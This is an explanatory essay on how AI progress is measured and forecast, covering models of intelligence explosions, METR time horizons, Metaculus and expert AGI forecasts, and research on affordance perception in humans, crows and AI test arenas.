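METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, is somewhat like tasks per failure. Ord argues that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of task in METR's benchmark, mostly routine professional work on a computer, at any length and with perfect reliability. The system might still be bad at learning from experience, need far more examples than a person, or lack creativity. Another system might still surpass it by solving much harder computer problems or using much less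 computing power. So forecasting an infinite time horizon by a certain date isn't absurd, because it doesn't mean forecasting infinite intelligence.

Computing efficiency may have the same weakness. Much of AI's recent progress has come from training models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord doubts that current methods would produce good results on other tasks even with unlimited computing power, so efficiency could go to infinity while some abilities stayed below human level.

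### Growth faster than exponential but never infinite

With the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A* instead, *A* grows doubly exponentially, like e^(e^*t*), which is faster than any exponential but finite at every date. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number because researchers learn a little from one another.

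An equation gives a singularity if the times taken by each small gain in *A*, added up as *A* goes to infinity, have a finite total. That total depends on how fast *A* grows at every level, so measurements over a few years can't show whether it is finite. An *r* of 1.2 in recent data is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but *r* could fall later.

### Generation time

These equations also treat improvement as continuous, although developers have to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time*. If it never falls below a month, there can be at most twelve generations in a year. Each adds a finite gain, so the year's total gain is also finite.

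A singularity requires infinitely many generations before some date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers and then run twice as fast themselves. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. If each generation instead took two years divided by its number (2, 1, ⅔, ½ and so on), the generation time would still shrink towards zero, but too slowly for a singularity. The hundredth generation would be complete after about 10 years and the millionth after about 29, and the total time would keep growing without limit.

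A singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, however large the gain per generation. Ord calls this requirement the *Zeno condition*. If it holds, a fixed gain per generation is enough for a singularity, and so are shrinking gains if their sum grows without limit.

Forecasters often track the doubling time instead, but it can mislead them. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months and multiplies *A* by 2, then by 4, then by 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half, much as it does before a singularity. But there are still only two generations a year, so *A* is finite at every date.

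Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The software around a model can change in seconds, but it accounts for a small part of AI improvement, and training a new model takes months. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI shortened generation times, then settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. He doesn't find this reassuring, because progress at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of advances every year.

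### How efficiency replaces intelligence in the economic models

Economists have a way to avoid measuring intelligence at all. They start with an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their basic productivity. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent *β*, which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

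If the number of researchers is fixed, *A* has an exponent of 1 − *β*, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Now let *A* be the computing efficiency of AI that can do research as well as a person. If AI does all the research, *L* is again computing power times efficiency, *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

With *C* fixed, this is the growth equation again, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is therefore explosive if *λ* is greater than *β*, because the extra labour from better efficiency then outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If *β* is 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

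Chan and colleagues use *r* for a different quantity, the returns to research effort, which is *λ*/*β* in this notation. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.5, this ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2, but one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does. Researchers can estimate the ratio by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Replacing *A* with its square changes the exponent but not the ratio. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that returns at that level would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it.

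*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the whole economy. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

Efficiency is much more practical to measure than intelligence. A system that needs half the computing power for the same work is twice as efficient, and we can say so without defining intelligence. But the standard model, which is based on efficiency, treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implies that enough first-year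 computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

Tadepalli tracks two quantities: efficiency, and capability, by which he means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks that still need people, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more and more tasks. He sets a threshold of 1 for each and estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with wide uncertainty in both. When he varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, an explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, though he warns that this figure isn't a probability. He considers it a firmer result that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

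Tadepalli's capability measure is bounded, like accuracy, so he tracks the share of work that still needs people. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of what remains. If AI can do half of the work now, it will be able to do 80% after one doubling and 92% after two. As with tasks per failure, AI's share grows by less with each doubling, even though the human share falls by the same proportion each time.

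His model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-only explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do.

Another questionable assumption is that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to test each change before they build on it. He argues that only so many researchers can usefully work at once, and that raising this limit takes research too. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard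 result holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology improves, the explosion is slower. If it rises more slowly still, there may be faster exponential growth but no explosion. Past rates of efficiency growth can't show which case applies, because there were probably too few human researchers to reach the limit.

### A threshold for self-amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the start of an explosion as a threshold, like the one that determines whether an epidemic spreads. His reproduction number is

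*R* = *χa*/*σ*

where *a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and *σ* is how much harder the gain makes further research. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 6%, half of that survives, and research becomes 2% harder. Then *R* is 1.5, and the effect of the gain grows from one generation to the next. If *R* is below 1, the effect dies away.

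The threshold isn't tied to any level of intelligence. A company with plenty of staff and chips can progress quickly with *R* below 1, while a system with *R* above 1 may at first amplify its gains too slowly for anyone to notice. A steep benchmark curve is therefore poor evidence that self-amplification has begun. The delay between generations also limits growth. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, an effect can grow at most 1.5-fold per delay, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research a company does. Burtsev adds that *R* falls again as the opportunities within one approach to AI run out.

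The threshold depends on the scale used to measure capability, though not on the level of capability. Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen. Suppose two companies' efficiency doubles every year and one company is 10% ahead. It stays 10% ahead, so its lead is constant on a logarithmic scale, and *R* is exactly 1. If capability were measured by efficiency itself, the gap would double every year and the same companies would count as self-amplifying. The logarithm seems the better choice, because otherwise even ordinary exponential growth would pass the test.

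### Claims that don't depend on the measure

Only claims about which system is better and when each one arrives hold on every scale. Suppose people working alone would need ten years to get from one AI system to a particular better one, but need only one year with AI's help. That is a tenfold speed-up on any measure, whether accuracy, tasks per failure or Elo. Defining an explosion as years of progress compressed into months therefore depends less on the choice of measure than defining it as progress that keeps getting faster. The generation time doesn't depend on the measure either, because it is a length of calendar time.

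Nobody can observe how long people working alone would have taken, so a forecaster has to extend past trends, and the forecast again depends on the measure. If the four systems in the opening example came out a year apart, a forecaster who expects accuracy to rise by another 1.25 points will predict a perfect system next year, while one who expects tasks per failure to double again will predict a system that still fails once in every 160 tasks.

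## How forecasters turn benchmark results into dates

To put a date on AGI, a forecaster needs an event that people will recognise when it happens. Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's predictions, uses tests for this purpose. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* defines an AGI as a single system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

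- Pass a Turing test, by convincing judges in conversation that it is human, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas. A typical one says that the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big, and asks what "it" is.
- Match the 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
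- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be integrated enough to explain its answers or talk about the game as it plays, so a developer can't bundle several specialised programs together. A credible statement from the developer that the system can do all this is enough to settle the question. If people dispute it, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

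Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general AI" and has a stricter question about the "first general AI system".

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pass | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Conversation | Turing test at the Loebner Silver standard | Two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
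| Knowledge and reasoning | Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics | Questions from many fields, programming problems |
| Other | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assembling a physical model |
| Median forecast, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The forecasts come from Metaculus, where about 1,800 people have answered the weaker question and 1,900 the stricter one. Even the stricter tests may not capture what people mean by AGI. In a small Manifold prediction market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not call the system that passes them an AGI.

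In October 2025, the median answer to Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 17 October 2027, and the median for the stricter question was June 2033. Over the following year, the stricter date moved more than two and a half years earlier, but the weaker one moved only six weeks. Perhaps AI progressed on the weaker tests as forecasters had expected. They may also think that AI's ability is no longer the main obstacle to meeting the weaker definition. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify it, and someone has to test it on an old video game.

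### When the takeoff clock starts

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is a Metaculus question about the time between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026, the median answer was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 8 months to almost ten years. This period may differ from the length of takeoff, because it starts when a system passes the four tests, none of which involves AI research.

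Suppose superintelligence arrives in January 2031. If a company shows in September 2027 that its system passes all four tests, the wait from then to superintelligence is 40 months. If no company tries *Montezuma's Revenge* until September 2029, the wait is 16 months, even though AI research has gone equally fast in both cases.

The medians also seem inconsistent. Adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. A superintelligence that can't pass the stricter tests is conceivable, since one of them requires manual skill, but the mismatch may also have more mundane causes. Only 357 people answered the question about the wait, so the medians come from different groups of forecasters. Adding medians can also give too early a date, because when two waits could each be very long, the median total wait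 is usually longer than the sum of the two medians.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Many forecasters prefer to extrapolate a trend, and the one they use most is METR's time horizon. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. METR constructs it in five steps:

1. It collects tasks of very different lengths. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original suite combined three benchmarks. They range from 66 snippets of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.
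2. It times skilled people on the tasks. One task, to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.
3. It has a model attempt the tasks and records how often it succeeds at each.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, much like the one behind Epoch AI's index, with human working time as the measure of difficulty.
5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the model's 50% time horizon.

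The curve in step 4 is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, and one can write it as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If 16 hours is taken as exact, *k* is about 0.84 and the curve predicts:

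| Time a person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 3.1 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 32% |
| 2,000 hours | 2% |

So the same model has a horizon of two working days or four minutes, depending on how much failure one will accept. The ends of the table are extrapolations, and METR had no year-long tasks to check the last row against. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that METR reports the 50% figure mainly because it can measure the middle of the curve more precisely than the ends.

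A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success varies from task to task. According to a METR rule of thumb that Wiblin reports, the model always succeeds at about a third of tasks of that length, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help only with the middle third.

### What limits the measurement

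To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans 15 months of progress. In May, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

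*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, reports results on a new suite of longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The new suite therefore extends the range of task lengths that METR can measure, although METR had to estimate how long people would need for some of the added tasks.

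Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is a fairly ordinary part of AI research, so this result is directly relevant to takeoff.

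Most critics of the time horizon accept that models are improving but question what METR's tasks represent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR had already acknowledged. In the original suite, a program could score every task, no task involved working with other agents, few required the careful use of a limited resource, and few punished a single mistake severely. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since writing software is a large part of knowledge work. But these differences suggest that a model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a shorter one on typical office work.

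Another source of doubt is that the people METR timed were new to the code they worked on. Wiblin thinks an employee who knew the code well might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks. In the extreme case that this were true of every task, all the horizons would be a tenth as long. The doubling time wouldn't change, but AI would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, or 13 months later at four months per doubling.

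Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of their difficulty. A task can take a person a long time because it is intricate or merely because it is tedious, and a machine may struggle only with the intricate one. His objection is not decisive for METR's suite, because human time predicts reasonably well which of its tasks models fail. That is why the curve fits, but nobody knows how far the relationship extends beyond software.

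### From a horizon to an automated coder

According to Witkin, AI Futures Project has called METR's suite the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group uses it to forecast the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's coders. It combines METR's figures for the current time horizon and the doubling time with its own guess at the horizon such a system would need.

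With a constant doubling time *d*, the calculation is

months needed = *d* × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes just under seven doublings, or about 28 months at four months per doubling. Reaching 6,000 hours, or three working years, takes about 34 months. If the forecaster requires 80% reliability, the starting point is 3.1 hours, and reaching 2,000 hours takes about 37 months.

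In the group's update for the first quarter of 2026, its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut the time horizon he requires of an Automated Coder from three years to one. In this simple calculation, that change alone moves the forecast date six months earlier, although no AI system has improved. He may well have had good reasons to revise his guess, but someone who sees only the new date could easily mistake the revision for evidence of progress in AI.

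The doubling time makes a bigger difference. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The writer Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's data, gives 129 days since 2023 and 188 days since 2019. The table shows the number of months needed for each combination.

| Doubling time | 16 to 2,000 hours | 16 to 6,000 hours | 3.1 to 2,000 hours | 3.1 to 6,000 hours |
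|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 | 25 | 27 | 32 |
| 4 months | 28 | 34 | 37 | 44 |
| 129 days | 30 | 36 | 40 | 46 |
| 188 days | 43 | 53 | 58 | 67 |

If the count starts in April 2026, the forecast dates range from December 2027 to November 2031, even though they all use the same benchmark and the same model. Raising the required reliability from 50% to 80% delays the date by nine months at the four-month pace, while switching from the fastest trend to the slowest delays it by almost two years.

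The November results give a similar date. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September 2026, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 2,000 hours around May 2028. The earlier calculation, which started from 16 hours and assumed a doubling every four months, gives August 2028.

All these figures assume the doubling time stays constant. It could lengthen if developers run short of chips, or shorten if AI speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found signs that progress there had roughly doubled in speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

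Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches 2,000 hours after about 21 months and 6,000 hours after about 24, so Kokotajlo's change would save only three months. After 40 months the horizon would be infinite, though, as Ord argues, this would not mean infinite intelligence. The required horizon therefore matters less to forecasters who expect doublings to speed up, but they have to justify expecting the speed-up.

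The AI Futures Project has moved its published dates both earlier and later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the group's original scenario in April 2025, with coding agents setting off an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence arriving by early 2028. By January 2026, the group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*. Kokotajlo says the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario, so its views changed less than these dates suggest.

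### A demanding definition and a later date

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gets much later dates. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the experts' median probability for that was 80%. Without that assumption, the date by which the typical expert thinks AGI is more likely than not would be later than 2050.

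The institute defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the last occupation in which AI reaches that level sets the date. If AI overtakes top programmers in 2028 and top accountants in 2031 but top negotiators only in 2048, AGI arrives in 2048 under this definition. AI could pass all of Metaculus' weaker tests twenty years earlier without either forecast being wrong.

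Definitions can't explain the whole difference, because the institute's superforecasters have also been too cautious about a precisely defined question. gentic.news (2026) reports that in early May the best superforecasters expected the longest 80% horizon on METR's suite to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026. Mythos reached that range the same month, so they had underestimated how fast models would improve. One miss on a software benchmark doesn't show that the 2047 forecast for negotiators is too late, but it is a reason to suspect that the same caution affects the superforecasters' longer-range forecasts.

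### A sceptic's use of ARC-AGI

Sceptics also draw conclusions from benchmarks. In April 2025, one predicted in an online forum post that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The first reason listed was that leading models did badly on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, although people find the puzzles easy. In the discussion that followed, the poster pointed out that models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 had scored 0% on version 2, and that even the best reasoning models were below 5%.

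One reader replied that a rise from 0.8% to 4% in about a year was more than two doublings, and so faster than Moore's law. The author answered that by that method, a rise from zero to 4% would be infinitely fast. Both had a point, but a few scores near zero can't support an extrapolation to either fast or slow progress.

By the end of 2025 a model in a harness had scored 54% on version 2. Metaculus forecasters now expect the best score before 2027 to be 96.5%. The author had said in advance that even a perfect score would not show that a system was an AGI, and that solving the puzzles was only a minimal requirement. It is consistent to count a low score against AGI without counting a high score for it, because a system can meet a minimal requirement without meeting the others.

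The low scores were good evidence that AI fell short of AGI in April 2025, but weak evidence about 2030, because they didn't show how long AI would keep failing. A forecaster who extends METR's trend at least has a rate of progress to work with, while the sceptic had only scores from one point in time and mistakenly assumed they would rise slowly.

The prediction may still come true. The rise in ARC-AGI scores removes one of the reasons for it but doesn't affect the others, which are surveys of experts, the lack of any clear effect of AI on productivity, and the author's view that AGI needs scientific breakthroughs that nobody is close to making.

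### Disagreements about definitions and about facts

One way to separate disagreement about definitions from disagreement about evidence is to keep the forecasters the same and change the definition. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, two definitions of human-level AI gave dates 69 years apart. Different evidence can hardly explain that gap, because both dates come from the same survey. On Metaculus, where the people forecasting the two questions probably overlap a good deal, the stricter tests add about three years.

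Experts and superforecasters both forecast AGI as the institute defines it, and their dates were only three years apart. The two groups might still disagree about particular occupations, but the gap between their dates is small compared with the gap between either group's date and AI Futures Project's.

That gap mixes both kinds of disagreement. AI Futures Project forecasts when a system will be able to replace coders, and the institute forecasts when one will beat nearly all professionals. Someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and the institute's AGI in 2050, but only if they reject a fast takeoff. If an automated coder soon led to superintelligence, AI would surpass negotiators within a few years of surpassing programmers, and even very demanding definitions would give similar dates. Whether the choice of definition shifts the date by two years or by twenty therefore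 depends partly on the factual question of whether an intelligence explosion happens.

Wiblin changed his own forecast because of new evidence, while still forecasting the same event, the full automation of AI research and development. In January 2026 he thought this would begin to look plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved the date to 2028, because useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected and AI companies' revenue had grown very quickly. METR's horizons also kept growing, but he had already expected that, so it did not shorten his forecast. He counted AI's poor results at running real shops and cafés as evidence for a later date.

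In July Wiblin also said that nobody could tell whether AI was improving faster on neat tasks or on messy ones. Naam tried to answer this in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside the AI companies. He calculates that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real research and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far less than the working week that METR's suite suggests.

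The comparison is rough, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than messiness and the time a person would have taken is an estimate. But an error of a factor of two would still leave a large gap. If the gap stays at 33 times, real work lags behind the benchmark by five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace, and a forecaster can add that delay to the benchmark-based date. Naam argues that the gap is widening, based on a few months of evidence from OpenAI. If he is right, horizons in real work double more slowly than METR's, and the delay grows the further ahead one forecasts.

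## Perceiving what a situation allows (affordances)

Benchmark tasks usually specify what a model must produce and which tools it may use. In messier work, a person often has to notice first what the situation makes possible, such as using a chair as a ladder. Psychologists call such a possibility an *affordance*, and some consider the ability to perceive affordances basic to animal and human intelligence. Few of the benchmarks behind takeoff forecasts test this ability directly. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, because its players have to find out what the keys do.

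### Gibson's definition

In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), the psychologist James Gibson defines the affordances of an environment as what it "offers the animal", for good or ill. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough. How large and rigid it has to be depends on the animal, so a pond can support a water bug but not a cow. An affordance is therefore an action that a situation makes possible for a creature with a given body and skills, whether or not the creature notices it. For example, a ledge at a person's knee height affords sitting even if that person never sees it.

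Perceiving an affordance is different from recognising an object. Gibson's example is a stone, which can serve as a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or part of a wall. Someone can see these uses without having a name for the stone. Conversely, a program that correctly labels a photograph "chair" may have no information about whether the chair would hold a person standing on it.

Gibson also made the more ambitious claim that people perceive affordances directly, without first working out an object's size, shape and material. Psychologists still dispute this. But even if people infer affordances from such properties, they need some way to relate what they see to their own bodies.

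### Measuring an affordance

Gibson wrote that physicists' units can't measure an affordance, because the measurement has to be relative to the animal. In *Perceiving affordances* (1984), the psychologist W. H. Warren showed how to make such a measurement for stairs. He varied the height of the step, or riser, in relation to people's leg length and asked which stairs looked climbable. *Climbability*, a short summary of this research, puts the boundary at 88% of leg length, which Warren calculated by subtracting a person's sitting height from their standing height. With *R* for riser height and *L* for leg length, the stairs look climbable if

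*R*/*L* < 0.88

The tallest step that looks climbable is 66 centimetres for someone with 75-centimetre legs and 79 centimetres for someone with 90-centimetre legs, so a 70-centimetre step looks climbable only to the second person. Both limits are about 0.88 of leg length. The ratio of step height to leg length therefore predicts both judgments, which no measurement of the step alone could do.

Warren predicted this boundary from a model of the mechanics of climbing, rather than simply fitting it to people's answers. Measurements of the energy people used while climbing also predicted which risers they preferred by eye. This is better evidence of validity than most AI benchmarks have, because Warren could compare what people saw with what their bodies could do.

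Even in affordance research, the result depends on which criterion researchers choose. Franchak and Adolph (2014) point out that researchers define the boundary between possible and impossible actions in very different ways. Some use the smallest doorway a person can get through, and others use the highest barrier that makes a person duck. The first is a limit on ability, while the second also reflects caution, since people may duck under a barrier they could have walked under upright.

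### Sloman on what can and can't happen

Gibson was mainly interested in what the perceiver can do. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thinks that people and some animals also perceive what can and can't happen in the world, regardless of who or what causes it. He calls the simplest of these possible changes *proto-affordances*. *Architectural and Representational Requirements for Seeing Processes, Proto-affordances and Affordances* (2008) argues that affordances can be built from them. Suppose a child can't reach a toy but can reach the end of a string attached to it. Pulling a slack string can straighten it, and pulling a straight string moves a loose object attached to its other end. A child who sees both possibilities can see that pulling will bring the toy closer once the string is straight.

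Constraints matter as much as possibilities in Sloman's account. *Natural Vision and Mathematics* (2016) gives the example of an object supported at only two points, which can tip either way around the line joining them. Keeping it steady requires a third point of support away from that line, with the object's centre of gravity above the triangle the three points form. Someone who understands this can apply it to three pillars of different heights without ever having balanced anything on pillars.

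Sloman thinks this kind of understanding led to mathematics. A child can arrange twelve blocks in a rectangle with several rows and columns, but not eleven or thirteen. A hundred failures with thirteen blocks would make success look unlikely, but they wouldn't show that the next attempt must fail. A child who sees why it must fail has discovered something about prime numbers. In *Why (and how) did biological evolution produce mathematicians?*, Sloman calls such discoveries "toddler theorems". Children first discover them through play and later understand that they must be true. For example, someone who walks round a house the other way sees its features in reverse order. He suspects that ancient Greek geometry grew out of the same abilities, with several added layers of self-monitoring.

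This is a conjecture about evolution, and Sloman supports it mostly with everyday examples rather than experiments. He also concluded that AI can't come to understand what is necessary or impossible by learning from statistics. That conclusion looks weaker now than it did in 2016, because language models learn by statistical methods and can still write valid proofs. But Sloman had already said that passing mathematics exams wouldn't be enough. He wanted to know how people discovered geometry by looking at shapes, before there were textbooks, and a model trained on textbooks can't easily show that.

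### Betty the crow

One of Sloman's examples was Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow. In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002), Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik describe offering two crows a choice between a straight wire and a hooked one for lifting a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. On the fifth trial, the other crow, a male, took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and used it to get the food.

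Weir and colleagues then ran more trials with only a straight wire, nine centimetres long. In nine of the ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and retrieved the food. In the other, the male retrieved it with the straight wire. Betty usually wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. As far as Weir and colleagues knew, her only experience with pliable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees had repeatedly failed to straighten a bent pipe to reach an apple unless people coached them.

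*Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of cockatoos, notes that children up to the age of five also failed to bend a wire into a hook, and that most didn't succeed until they were eight. An intelligence test that consisted only of this task would rank Betty above most seven-year-olds.

Later fieldwork made Betty's success less surprising. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (2016), Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues report that 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems, and that ten of the birds deliberately bent the shafts. One wedged its stick into a hole and pulled it sideways, much as Betty had done with her wire. The crows' favourite shrub has stems that stay bent if a bird flexes them far enough, although Weir and colleagues had thought Betty's method unlikely to work with natural materials, and Sloman wrote that twigs either break or spring back. The same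 vigorous pull that bends these stems also puts a sharp bend in a wire.

Betty was caught young in the wild, so she may have been following a routine that her species already had. If so, she started with more useful priors, like the Spanish speaker learning Portuguese. An observer who doesn't know about those priors will credit the bird with too much ingenuity, just as a reader who doesn't know that a model was trained on a benchmark's answers will credit it with too much reasoning.

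Rutz and colleagues say that a simple control would have told us more about what Betty understood, though they don't claim that she understood nothing. The control would be a task she could do without bending the wire. If she had bent it anyway, habit would be the better explanation. In all but one of the original trials, she tried the straight wire before she bent it. This hints that she wasn't acting from habit, but a bird that bends its tool whenever a first attempt fails would do the same.

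Betty's later tests are harder to explain by habit. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), Weir and Kacelnik describe giving her aluminium strips, some of which she had to straighten instead of bend. She modified the strip correctly on four of the five trials that required straightening, where a fixed habit of bending would have made the tool worse. But this evidence comes from one bird and five trials, and Rutz and colleagues now consider rooks the most convincing case of spontaneous hook-making, because nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to forage.

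### Testing AI like an animal

Researchers who study animals are used to problems of this kind, which is one reason to borrow their experiments for AI. In *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), Shevlin, Vold and colleagues describe the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition based on this idea. Developers could train their programs in a simulated playground with realistic physics, but the programs didn't see the test tasks in advance.

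Each task takes place in a square arena, where the program controls a ball-shaped body. It has to reach green or yellow spheres, which stand for food, and avoid red ones. The easiest tasks require only moving towards the food. Harder ones require going around a transparent wall, remembering food that has rolled out of sight, or using an object as a tool. There are 300 tests, each with three versions. Many test affordances, since the program has to see that it can climb a ramp or push a block out of the way.

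Over 60 entrants took part in the 2019 competition. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues gave 40 of the tasks to 59 children aged six to ten. *The Animal-AI Environment*, a later paper on the project, reports that the children did significantly better than the best programs, although many programs could solve individual tasks.

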